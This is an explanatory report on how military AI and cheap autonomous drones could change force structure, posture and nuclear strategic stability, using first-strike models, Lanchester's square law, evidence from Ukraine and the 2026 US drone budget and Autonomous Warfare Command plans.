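# How military use of AI could change force structure, posture and strategic stability

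## Force structure, posture and the incentive to strike first

Armed forces are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to weapons, headquarters and early-warning sensors. The software recognises objects, predicts events, recommends actions and steers some vehicles and weapons without a human operator. These systems could change what armed forces consist of and where governments station them. They could also change how nuclear-armed states judge one another, and so whether any of them sees a reason to use nuclear weapons first.

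All nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The paper deals mostly with AI outside the nuclear arsenal, whose influence on nuclear risk it calls "relatively underexplored". That description is fair. There is no public record of AI playing a part in a nuclear crisis, so claims about the danger rest on reasoning, wargames and surveys. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) argues that military AI could make forces more lethal, alter the balance between attack and defence and, without careful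 management, increase strategic instability. Most of the terms used in this debate date from the Cold War.

### What forces consist of and how they stand

Force structure is the units, people, weapons and commands that make up a military, and the proportions between them. *Force Structure 101* (Galvin, 2018) distinguishes it from modernisation and readiness, which defence budgets also fund. In Galvin's analogy from ancient Greece, modernisation pays for better swords, readiness keeps the swords sharp and the soldiers practised, and force structure sets the number of swords and soldiers. *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (Congressional Budget Office, 2021) gives the size, cost and function of elements of the American forces, such as armoured brigades and aircraft carrier strike groups.

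A recent example from conventional forces is the US Army's plan to add batteries that defend against small drones and battalions for mobile short-range air defence, while cutting other parts of the force (Congressional Research Service, *The 2024 Army Force Structure Transformation*, 2024). New weapons have often prompted such changes. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 update, *The 2024 Army Force Structure Transformation Initiative*, mentions tanks and nuclear weapons among the past causes. Nuclear forces also have a structure, made up of warheads, silos, submarines and bombers. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 600 to about 620 warheads during 2025, and that China now has more launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles than either Russia or the United States.

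Posture means where forces are, how ready they are and the declared rules under which a government would use them. According to Bradford's *Global Posture* (2022), the Pentagon understands overseas posture as forces, "footprints" (bases and other supporting infrastructure) and agreements with host countries. The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 changed posture because it moved troops, but it did not in itself abolish their units. For nuclear forces, readiness matters more than location. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nuclear powers keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from its missiles, although it may now deploy a few dozen.

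Force structure and posture are worth distinguishing because they change at different speeds, although usage varies and Bradford calls global posture an element of force structure. A government can raise the alert level of its existing missiles within hours, whereas introducing a new class of submarine takes many years.

### Second strikes and the meanings of stability

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. This requires a surviving chain of command to order the retaliation and weapons that survive, which is why states hide missiles in submarines and on road vehicles. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's military forces, here mainly its nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. A state that fears such an attack may adopt launch on warning, which means it stands ready to launch after its sensors detect an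 attack but before the attack lands.

Missiles with several independently aimed warheads show how force structure, posture and the incentive to strike first are connected. One such missile can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, so each side could gain by firing early and risks losing its own missiles if it waits. Kristensen and Korda note that Russia and the United States have for decades given this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert, and China is developing a similar arrangement.

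Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Many authors add a second condition, that no such state is under pressure to enlarge or change its forces. They call the first condition, as it applies during a confrontation, crisis stability, and the second arms-race stability. Others use the term more broadly. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, complains that the Russian government uses it "like some form of diplomatic spackling paste". Acton also borrows a list of possible meanings from Edward Warner, an American arms-control negotiator: the two conditions above, the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, or a world of peaceful and harmonious relations.

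Acton's definition is narrower than any on Warner's list. He considers a relationship stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. If a state fires a nuclear weapon because its army is losing, that is not crisis instability under this definition. Acton separates the two cases because they have different remedies. Survivable forces and better early warning help against fear of a first strike, while a weak state's reliance on nuclear threats may call for a better conventional balance.

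The definition also ties crisis and arms-race stability together, as one fear that works at different speeds:

| Time needed | What a fearful state can do | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to days | Use nuclear weapons first | No state has done so from this fear, but Soviet war plans of the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack |
| Hours to days | Raise alert levels; disperse bombers, submarines and mobile missiles | In October 1969 China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put nuclear forces on alert, fearing a Soviet strike |
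| Months to years | Move existing weapons | In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba, partly from fear of an American first strike |
| Years | Build more weapons or new kinds | The Soviet Union began a large build-up of long-range forces after 1962 |

These steps have drawbacks even when they protect a force. Dispersing mobile launchers makes them harder to hit, but it can look like preparation for war, and it raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

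Some strategists doubt that more stability is always better. They argue that a rival who fears a disarming American strike will be slower to start a conventional war or make nuclear threats, and they accept a somewhat higher risk of pre-emption in return. Davis (1989) took this argument seriously in the RAND study *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* but rejected most of it. This was partly because neither superpower was close to being able to disarm the other, so threats depended more on will than on the details of the arsenal. Better counterforce would weaken that premise.

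### Escalation, entanglement and two uses of AI

Analysts classify escalation by intent. In deliberate escalation, a state intends to raise the level of violence, for example by striking a rival's missiles because it believes an attack is imminent. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but does not expect its opponent to see the action as escalation. Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, such as a crew's launch without orders.

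A single war can involve more than one kind of escalation. In May 2025, India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both governments took care to keep the fighting conventional. If Pakistan had interpreted the strikes as an attempt to disarm it and responded with nuclear weapons, the escalation would have been inadvertent on India's side and deliberate on Pakistan's.

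The bases in that case are an example of entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, communications, bases or missiles. Five states field missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, according to Kristensen and Korda, and a government under fire from one cannot easily tell which kind is coming. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so an enemy who blinds them to win a conventional battle also deprives the nuclear force of warning. These satellites are nuclear-adjacent systems, meaning non-nuclear systems that nuclear forces depend on or that could threaten nuclear forces. Submarine detection and missile defence are also nuclear-adjacent.

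Much of the argument about AI concerns the systems around nuclear command, since outside experts assume that AI within nuclear command itself mostly does support work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. In either place, AI can be used to advise people or to act with some autonomy. SIPRI divides the advisory tools, called decision-support systems, by function. Descriptive software organises data into a picture of the situation, predictive software estimates what will happen next, and prescriptive software recommends a course of action. A human still decides in each case. Autonomy lets a machine carry out steps such as searching, tracking or guiding a missile without a person directing each one. Decision support affects nuclear danger mainly by changing what leaders believe, while autonomy does so mainly by changing what their forces can do.

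### The logic of striking first

The economist Thomas Schelling gave this problem its standard form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper. He asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would be content for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

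A simplified version takes one line of algebra. Let L1 be a state's loss if it strikes first, L2 its loss if its rival strikes first, and p its estimate of the probability that the rival is about to strike. Suppose the state loses nothing if nobody strikes. Striking now costs L1. Waiting costs L2 with probability p and nothing otherwise, an expected loss of p × L2. Striking first therefore looks better when

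p > L1/L2.

If, for illustration, L1 is 80 and L2 is 100, the threshold is 0.8, and a leader would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of an imminent attack before striking made sense. If the state then acquires weapons that would destroy most of the rival's missiles before launch, L1 might fall to 30 and the threshold to 0.3. A much weaker suspicion could then lead the state to strike, even though it is no more hostile than before.

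At the other extreme, if both sides have secure second-strike forces, retaliation would be equally bad whoever went first, so the ratio is 1 and no estimate of p can exceed it. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued for forces that need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when a warning light flashes.

Schelling (1980) gives the general formula in the chapter on this subject in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Striking first is worthwhile when the odds that the other side will attack, p/(1 − p), exceed the loss from attacking wrongly divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. In the example above, a mistaken attack means a loss of 80 and a mistaken wait means an extra loss of 20, so the odds must exceed four to one, again a probability of 0.8.

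Schelling's result is less alarming than the burglar story suggests, at least for calculating players. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being the victim of surprise −0.5. Suppose also that each side has some known chance of attacking through madness or error. If that chance is 0.2 for both, both hold back. If it is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, the side with the 0.2 chance attacks in self-defence, and the other, expecting this, attacks too. Fear therefore either adds nothing to the original risk or makes attack certain. A gradual spiral appears only when Schelling lets people shoot from nervousness, so that each one's fright increases the other's, or when decisions depend on warning systems that can miss an attack or report a false one.

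RAND's *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) later applied this kind of reasoning to real arsenals. It compared how badly a side would fare by striking first with how badly it would fare by waiting and risking an enemy strike, and found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the time. It also found that cutting the number of weapons alone did little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more than the totals.

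### What the inequality leaves out

A state that is losing a conventional war suffers a loss even if nobody launches a nuclear strike. The assumption that this loss is zero is therefore often false in the situations that matter most. If the loss is L0, the threshold becomes (L1 − L0)/(L2 − L0). With L0 at 20, the threshold of 0.8 falls only to 0.75, but the threshold of 0.3 falls to 0.125. Conventional defeat and good counterforce weapons together lower the threshold more than either does alone.

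Adding another variable would not fix the model's other omissions. It leaves out the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against any use of these weapons, which presumably holds leaders back well past the point where the calculation favours a first strike. Leaders are also uncertain about all of the quantities. Davis expected people in a crisis to give heavy weight to the worst case, or to the best case when desperate, and thought that a first strike would more probably come from a fatalistic conviction that total war was inevitable than from calculation. But Davis also observed that technical military calculations seldom overawe political leaders and that staff procedures check rash judgement.

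The formula leaves out domestic politics as well, because it assumes a single decision-maker with a single set of values. Schelling noticed that a voting body whose members have different thresholds could behave quite differently from one person. The formula also assumes a single rival. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* points out that the criterion was developed when two superpowers owned almost all the weapons, and that the arsenals of Britain, France and China complicate it. Acton adds that a frightened state might well prefer a limited nuclear strike, meant to scare its opponent into backing down, to the all-out attack that Cold War models assumed.

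So the thresholds can't be used to predict what a particular government would do. The inequality is more useful for showing the direction of an effect, since a lower L1/L2 or a higher p, other things equal, increases the incentive to strike first.

### How AI enters the calculation

AI affects the incentive to strike first indirectly, by changing what forces can do and what they consist of. Governments then change where they put those forces and how ready they keep them. Rivals reassess their own risk and may alter their forces in turn. China's nuclear build-up is a possible example. SIPRI researchers think one of its drivers is probably concern about American conventional weapons, which the researchers expect to become more autonomous.

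AI can lower L1/L2 if it helps one side find and destroy the other's weapons, or raise it if it helps weapons survive. It can also change p, leaders' estimate of the likelihood of an attack, because that estimate depends on warning data and analysis that software increasingly handles. Better software could correct an estimate that is too high as easily as worse software could inflate it.

Military use of AI can also change how often crises begin, which the inequality does not cover. Davis separated the probability of a crisis from the probability that a crisis ends in a first strike, and warned that a small risk becomes a large one when it is run many times. If each crisis carried a 1 per cent chance of a first strike, the combined chance would be just under 10 per cent over ten crises and about 18 per cent over twenty. Forces that made confrontation easier and more frequent could therefore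 nearly double the danger without changing L1, L2 or p.

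## Why AI favours large numbers of cheap weapons

Part of the price of a fighter aircraft comes from equipping it for a pilot, who needs a cockpit, an ejection seat and life support. The air force also has to train pilots for years and then keep them flying so that they stay in practice. If software flies the aircraft, most of these costs disappear, and an air force can treat its aircraft more like missiles, storing them for years and testing them occasionally. The American research institute RAND makes this comparison in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), in which Zachary Burdette and six co-authors argue that AI could shift the advantage from small numbers of excellent weapons to large numbers of adequate ones.

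### What software replaces

In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 talk, Scharre reported after visiting Ukraine that both sides use drones heavily and that people pilot most of them remotely. These drones depend completely on a radio link, so an enemy can defeat them by jamming it with radio noise. The number of operators also limits how many drones can attack at once, since a person steering a small drone into a target can't steer another at the same time.

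With software that recognises a target and steers towards it, a drone can finish its attack after losing contact with its operator, and one person can supervise several drones. Companies already sell AI modules for this kind of targeting, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College. But if people still steer most drones, the war in Ukraine is better evidence about cheap weapons than about autonomous ones.

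Accurate guidance has also become cheap. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* cites a Russian claim that 77.7 per cent of Lancet drones, which destroy themselves on impact, hit their targets. Many of those targets were worth millions of dollars. At that rate Russia would need about 1.3 Lancets per hit. The figure comes from the side that fired the weapons, so it may well be too high, but even at a quarter of the claimed rate Russia would need only about five per hit.

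The political scientist Michael Horowitz coined the term "precise mass" for this combination of large numbers with accuracy that once required costly cruise missiles. The related term "affordable mass" refers to the price of the whole force. Burdette and colleagues estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American aircraft, according to ScienceBlog's summary of their study, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Military planners call a weapon attritable if it is cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, by another RAND group (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), discusses attritable systems that cost orders of magnitude less than existing weapons and are still good enough for the job.

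The estimates of future prices are uncertain. Fighters have become more expensive with each generation for decades, a pattern known as Augustine's law after the aerospace executive Norman Augustine. *Updating Augustine's Law*, published by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), extends his figures to 2024 and examines how cheap autonomous fighters could change the trend. It warns that official cost models may miss large savings. NASA's model predicted that developing the Falcon 9 rocket in the agency's usual way would cost almost $4 billion, more than ten times what SpaceX spent. But this is a single successful example, and military programmes often become more expensive as officials add requirements. Burdette and colleagues themselves warn against fitting every robot with the best available equipment.

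### Lanchester's square law

The usual mathematical argument for numbers dates from the First World War, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for the losses of two forces shooting at each other. Suppose one side has Q high-quality aircraft and the other has N simpler ones, and each high-quality aircraft destroys enemies k times as fast as a simple one does. In any short interval the simpler force loses aircraft in proportion to k × Q, and the high-quality force loses them in proportion to N. It follows that the quantity

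k × Q² − N²

stays the same throughout the battle, because both terms shrink at the same rate, 2 × k × Q × N. If the quantity is positive, the high-quality force wins, and if it is negative, the simpler force wins. The fighting strength of a force is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its number.

A larger force fires more shots and loses a smaller share of its strength to each enemy hit, so its combat strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the effectiveness of each weapon. An aircraft nine times as effective as each of its opponents is therefore evenly matched against three of them, since three squared is nine.

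Burdette and colleagues base the figure of nine on a comparison of fighters from 1945. They estimate that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft, and they think this is roughly the largest advantage a side can expect over a sophisticated opponent. ScienceBlog's summary gives the example of 300 high-quality autonomous fighters against 950 simpler drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left, the square root of the difference.

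The winner loses about 650 aircraft to destroy 300. Few governments would accept those losses if the aircraft had pilots. Software therefore matters to the argument because it makes each aircraft cheaper and because no crew are lost with it.

The price ratio strengthens the case for numbers. If a simple aircraft costs one unit and a high-quality one costs 4.7, the 300 high-quality aircraft cost 1,410 units and the 950 simple ones cost 950, so the winning side has spent about a third less. If it spends as much as its opponent, it can buy 1,410 aircraft and finish the battle with about 1,085. To break even at equal cost, a high-quality aircraft would have to be 4.7² times as effective as a simple one, or about 22 times. In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to outspend its opponent. Burdette and colleagues see the prospect of fielding the larger force for less money as new.

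The price ratio of 4.7 compares a robot with a crewed fighter, but both forces in the example are autonomous. An excellent autonomous fighter might cost less than a J-20, which would narrow the gap. The result also depends on the limit of nine. *Geek of the week*, an explanation of the square law on the Australian defence website The Strategist, describes an earlier RAND analysis that gave the American F-22 fighter an advantage of 27 to 1. With that advantage, each F-22 is an even match for 5.2 opponents, so a rival who could buy only 4.7 aircraft for the price of one would lose.

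### Testing the model

The victory of the 950 is narrow, because 900 would only have drawn. Small changes to the assumptions reverse it:

| Change to the example | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Simpler force | About 304 of 950 |
| 60 of the simpler aircraft break down or never arrive | High-quality force | About 45 of 300 |
| The simpler aircraft arrive in two equal waves | High-quality force | About 200 of 300 |
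| Strength rises in proportion to number, not its square | High-quality force | About 194 of 300 |

The square law applies only if every aircraft can reach the battle and find a target. Cheap aircraft tend to have shorter ranges, so they need bases near the enemy, and a few damaged runways could split the force into waves. Jamming could have the same effect as breakdowns. Basing also mattered for the Me 262, because Allied pilots learned to attack the jets during take-off and landing, when they could not use their speed. The model also leaves out repair, which favours the side that can return damaged aircraft to service faster.

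Lanchester's equations leave out some factors that would hurt the high-quality force. In them, every aircraft can fire for as long as the battle lasts, whereas real fighters carry only a few missiles. Each of the 300 would have to shoot down more than three opponents to destroy all 950. If each carried six missiles and half of them missed, the force would shoot down at most 900 before running out.

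A side that spends as much as its opponent has a large margin against most of these problems. With 1,410 simple aircraft, it would still win if it lost a third of them to breakdowns and jamming, or if it attacked in two equal waves.

The last row of the table shows a more serious difficulty. If strength rises only in proportion to number, the 300 have a strength of 9 × 300, or 2,700, and beat even 1,410 simple aircraft. This can happen when a battle breaks up into separate duels, because the extra aircraft have no targets. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, another US Army War College article, notes that concentration on the ground also stops helping once additional troops have no room to move and fire. Air losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War do not follow the square law, and massing aircraft seems to have brought no gain from concentration.

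Future air battles could fall between the linear and square laws, with a force's strength proportional to its number of aircraft raised to a power between one and two. If the more expensive aircraft is nine times as effective and costs 4.7 times as much, the cheaper force wins at equal cost when that power is above about 1.4. Nobody has fought a battle between large autonomous air forces, so there is no direct evidence of what the power would be. Long-range missiles and shared targeting data might let more aircraft fire at once than in 1940, which would move the power closer to two.

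One-way attack drones do not fit the model, because a drone that hits its target is destroyed and cannot fight in the next round.

### Many small units against few large ones

Large numbers can help even without the square law. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021), another RAND report, studies the advantage of being able to divide a force into smaller parts. Mosaic warfare is the Pentagon's name for fighting with many small, separable units instead of a few large ones. In a Colonel Blotto game, two commanders secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it.

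A small example shows how the advantage arises. Each side has six points of strength to divide among three battlefields. The mosaic side has six units of one point each, and its opponent has two units of three points each. The opponent can contest at most two battlefields. Suppose it does, and the mosaic side sends four units to one battlefield, chosen at random, and one unit to each of the others. Two times out of three, the four units meet and beat one of the large units while a single unit takes the empty battlefield, so the mosaic side wins two battlefields. Otherwise it wins one. On average it wins 1.67 of the three battlefields, although the two sides have equal total strength.

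Grana and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as both forces grow. This makes sense because a commander with hundreds of large units can also divide them finely. The advantage lasts at any force size if the forces have several kinds of capability whose effects differ between battlefields. Random breakdowns mostly reduce the expected size of the force, although a small mosaic force can tolerate a higher failure rate.

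The game is very abstract, and Grana and colleagues call for versions with realistic targets, limited supplies of missiles and reusable sensors. The game also leaves out communications. A commander can place six units precisely only if orders reach all six, and jamming makes this harder unless the units can act on their own. Autonomy would therefore make this advantage easier to get in a real war.

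### What expensive platforms still do

A small drone cannot carry a heavy bomb across an ocean. Range and payload require fuel, engines and a large airframe, and these cost money whether or not a pilot is aboard. Surviving near modern air defences may also require stealth, which is expensive. In a war in the western Pacific, where American bases are few and far apart, an aircraft without these qualities might be unable to take part.

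Supporters of expensive aircraft therefore want more of them. The US Air Force plans to buy 100 B-21 bombers and 185 F-47 fighters, but in 2026 the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, an American research group, called for 200 B-21s and 300 F-47s. An article in Military Strategy Magazine criticises the institute's position as a "doctrinaire focus" on quantities of stealth aircraft. The head of the US Indo-Pacific Command has told Congress that he would also favour 200 B-21s, partly for nuclear deterrence and partly for strikes deep inside defended territory.

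The value of uncrewed aircraft that accompany piloted jets is also disputed. The Financial Times' *From 'Top Gun' to Ghost Bats* (2026) cites work by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, which suggests that most configurations give a "less effective force mix" than spending the same money and people on extra weapons and decoys for the jets. This is a criticism of one kind of uncrewed aircraft more than of cheap mass, since an air force can also buy missiles and decoys in large numbers and lose them. It does suggest that the best number of expensive launch platforms is well above zero.

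### Cost exchange and cheap interceptors

For weapons that destroy themselves, analysts usually compare the cost of an attack with the cost of stopping it, which they call the cost exchange. In an invented example, an attacker launches 100 drones at $50,000 each, and the defender shoots down each one with a $1 million missile. The attacker has spent $5 million and the defender $100 million. The defender may still be right to fire, because a single drone might otherwise destroy a power station worth far more than a missile. But the defender cannot keep this up for long, especially if factories make drones faster than missiles.

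Now suppose the defender has interceptor drones that cost $5,000 each and needs three to shoot down each attacking drone. Defence costs $1.5 million and the attack still costs $5 million, so the exchange favours the defender. Cheap guidance makes such interceptors possible, so both sides benefit from the same technology.

For most of the war in Ukraine, Russia had the advantage in strike drones, and Ukraine had few effective and affordable countermeasures. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* reports that a rapid expansion of Ukraine's interceptor drones since January 2026 has blunted Russian attacks, especially those by slow drones such as the Shahed, Lancet and Molniya. It quotes Benjamin Remler, a specialist in defence against drones, who thinks Russia is now at a net disadvantage in strike weapons. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* reports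 that Ukrainian drone programmes have begun to outperform Russian ones at every level.

Cheap interceptors are much too slow to stop ballistic missiles, so defenders still need expensive missiles too. Defenders must also guard many places at once, while an attacker can choose where to concentrate, so even at a favourable price per interception they may not have enough interceptors in the right place.

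### Do drones change the balance of attack and defence?

Before the full-scale war in Ukraine, some analysts thought that drones had transformed warfare, mainly because of Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) disputed three common claims: that drones get through air defences and so favour the attacker, that their low price lets weak states match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary.

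Calcara and colleagues see drone warfare as part of a long-running competition between hiding and finding, rather than a revolution. Since at least the 1960s, air defences have been so lethal that aircraft, including drones, survive only by avoiding detection and enemy fire. Drones are vulnerable to jamming and missiles, they need skilled people and expensive supporting systems, and troops on the ground can hide from them. Calcara and colleagues compared the two accounts using evidence from three wars: Libya in 2019–2020, Syria in 2011–2021 and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. They found that air defences, electronic warfare and the skill of the troops mattered a great deal, and they advised governments to be cautious about radical changes to force structure.

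The study covers only large drones that fly for long periods at medium altitude, mostly weighing more than 600 kilograms. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, published by the same researchers in July 2022, argued that enthusiasts had paid too little attention to how vulnerable these drones are. The weapons that later became most common in Ukraine are far smaller and cheaper, and their users expect to lose them, so vulnerability is a weaker objection to their use.

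Since 2022, the evidence on the first claim has been mixed. The success of interceptors fits a continuing competition in which each advance brings a countermeasure. Fried (2025), writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, compares drone swarms with the German blitzkrieg but doubts that aerial drones will remain dominant, because countermeasures are developing quickly. Drones have also helped attackers on the ground. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* credits the growth of drone operations with much of Ukraine's success in retaking about 200 square kilometres (78 square miles) in five days of February 2026. Ukrainian drones now strike 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front. The area retaken in February was small, though, compared with the thousands of square kilometres that Ukrainian troops retook near Kharkiv in September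 2022, when drones were less numerous.

The second claim, that cheap drones help the weaker side, has held up better than Calcara and colleagues expected. Ukraine has used them to offset a larger opponent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Iran's drones have troubled much richer American and Gulf forces, and concludes that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural change in how wars are fought.

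The third claim remains weak, since infantry still hold ground in Ukraine. Skill may explain part of what observers attribute to drones. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, accept that drones are lethal but ask whether armies are failing to manoeuvre more because of weak institutions than because of the technology.

Calcara and colleagues seem right that drones give neither attackers nor defenders a lasting advantage, but their advice on force structure has held up less well. Ukraine regained its position in the air partly by building thousands of cheap interceptors, so even successful defence against drones has required a different mix of weapons. It is less clear how far other armed forces should copy that mix, because the front in Ukraine is on land and close to both sides' factories and bases.

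### Numbers and the incentive to strike first

The square law also shows why a small force of excellent aircraft is a tempting target. If a surprise attack destroys 100 of the 300 high-quality aircraft on the ground, the force's strength falls from 810,000 to 360,000, a loss of 56 per cent. Destroying 100 of the 950 simpler aircraft reduces that force's strength by only 20 per cent. A rival therefore gains less by striking first against a large force spread over many sites. This advantage disappears if the cheap aircraft are concentrated on a few airfields, and large numbers of accurate weapons also make it easier to attack many bases at once.

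Cheap weapons could also affect the risk that a state losing a conventional war will use nuclear weapons. A weak state that can defend itself with drones has less reason to rely on nuclear threats. But Russia's advantage in strike drones seems to have disappeared within months, and a government that loses its advantage so quickly may face a defeat it did not plan for.

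## How armed forces are reorganising, and what slows them

If cheap weapons in large numbers win battles, armed forces need people to operate them, factories to replace them and commanders who want them. Several governments have begun making these changes, but officials often describe plans as though troops already had the equipment, so this section labels each change by its stage. A weapon is *fielded* when troops have it, *funded* when the legislature has approved the money for it, and *requested* while the legislature is still considering the money. A change is *announced* when a government has declared it but not yet carried it out.

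### American money

In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative, which aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Most were Switchblades, one-way attack drones that cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly against Russian jamming in Ukraine. Most expendable drones used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

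Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that procedure was a main cause. The initiative had no budget, so its money came through the military services, which insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade aircraft and its munition. Officials have an obvious reason to blame procedure, and Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing.

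The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that oversees the development of drones and other uncrewed systems, has since absorbed Replicator. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon requested about 240 times as much, $53.6 billion, for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. DAWG would have up to five years to spend that money. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the request slightly higher, at $54.6 billion, and suggests that the increase would be the largest any defence programme or office has ever had in one year.

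Of the $53.6 billion, $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems and $14.4 billion would pay for defences against them, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. Another $13.5 billion is for contested logistics, meaning supply under enemy attack. The rest is $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, which lets machines work together, and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel. Less than a third of the money would buy uncrewed systems, and the planners evidently expected supplying a force under attack to cost almost as much.

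In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon also wanted roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. Most of this is probably the same money as the $53.6 billion, though Oliverio treats the two as separate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists the $53.6 billion as part of a $350 billion reconciliation request, and the Congressional Research Service says that the Pentagon requested nearly all the money for its Drone Dominance programme as mandatory funding, the kind that reconciliation provides.

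By 5 December 2026 Congress had approved none of it. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that the $350 billion bill "is not going to happen", though he thought about $100 billion might pass (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said the administration was not considering reconciliation for next year (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

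The annual spending bills would provide much less. The House Appropriations Committee has approved a bill with $1 billion for DAWG. The Senate committee's bill has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone weapons, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG, according to MeriTalk. That $3 billion would be about 13 times what DAWG received in 2026 but less than 6 per cent of the request. Neither bill is law. The government is running on a stopgap measure that expires on 11 December, and Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* says Congress will probably need another.

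Senators also object to the form of the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies will not invest in factories on the basis of a single payment, and that stopgap laws do not extend programmes that depend on reconciliation. It adds that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money. The Pentagon responds that DAWG would buy heavily in the first years and then taper its orders, to keep production lines open without building too many drones. This plan would work only if later Congresses kept paying for it.

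### A new command

The American military services, such as the Army and Navy, recruit, train and equip troops, and combatant commands use those troops in operations. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would do some of both. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would have "service-like authorities" and that the target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027. The nearest precedent is Special Operations Command, which has its own budget and buys some of its own equipment.

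Hegseth also announced new occupational specialties in each service, so that people can make a career in robotics. This could matter because a soldier who learns to fly drones and must then return to the infantry to be promoted takes the skill away from the drone unit. Each service will also set up its own part of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

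A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command. Its memo of 30 November set deadlines of 4 December for guidance on robotics careers, 31 December for talks with Congress about the command's powers, and 7 January 2027 for giving the president a commander's name (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

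Accounts differ on how much the plan depends on Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs legislation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress afterwards, but that the command's budget and purchasing powers may require a new statute. If that is right, the Pentagon could set up a headquarters without new legislation but might not be able to give it the powers that would distinguish it from other commands. According to the memo, Hegseth could instead delegate some of his own authority.

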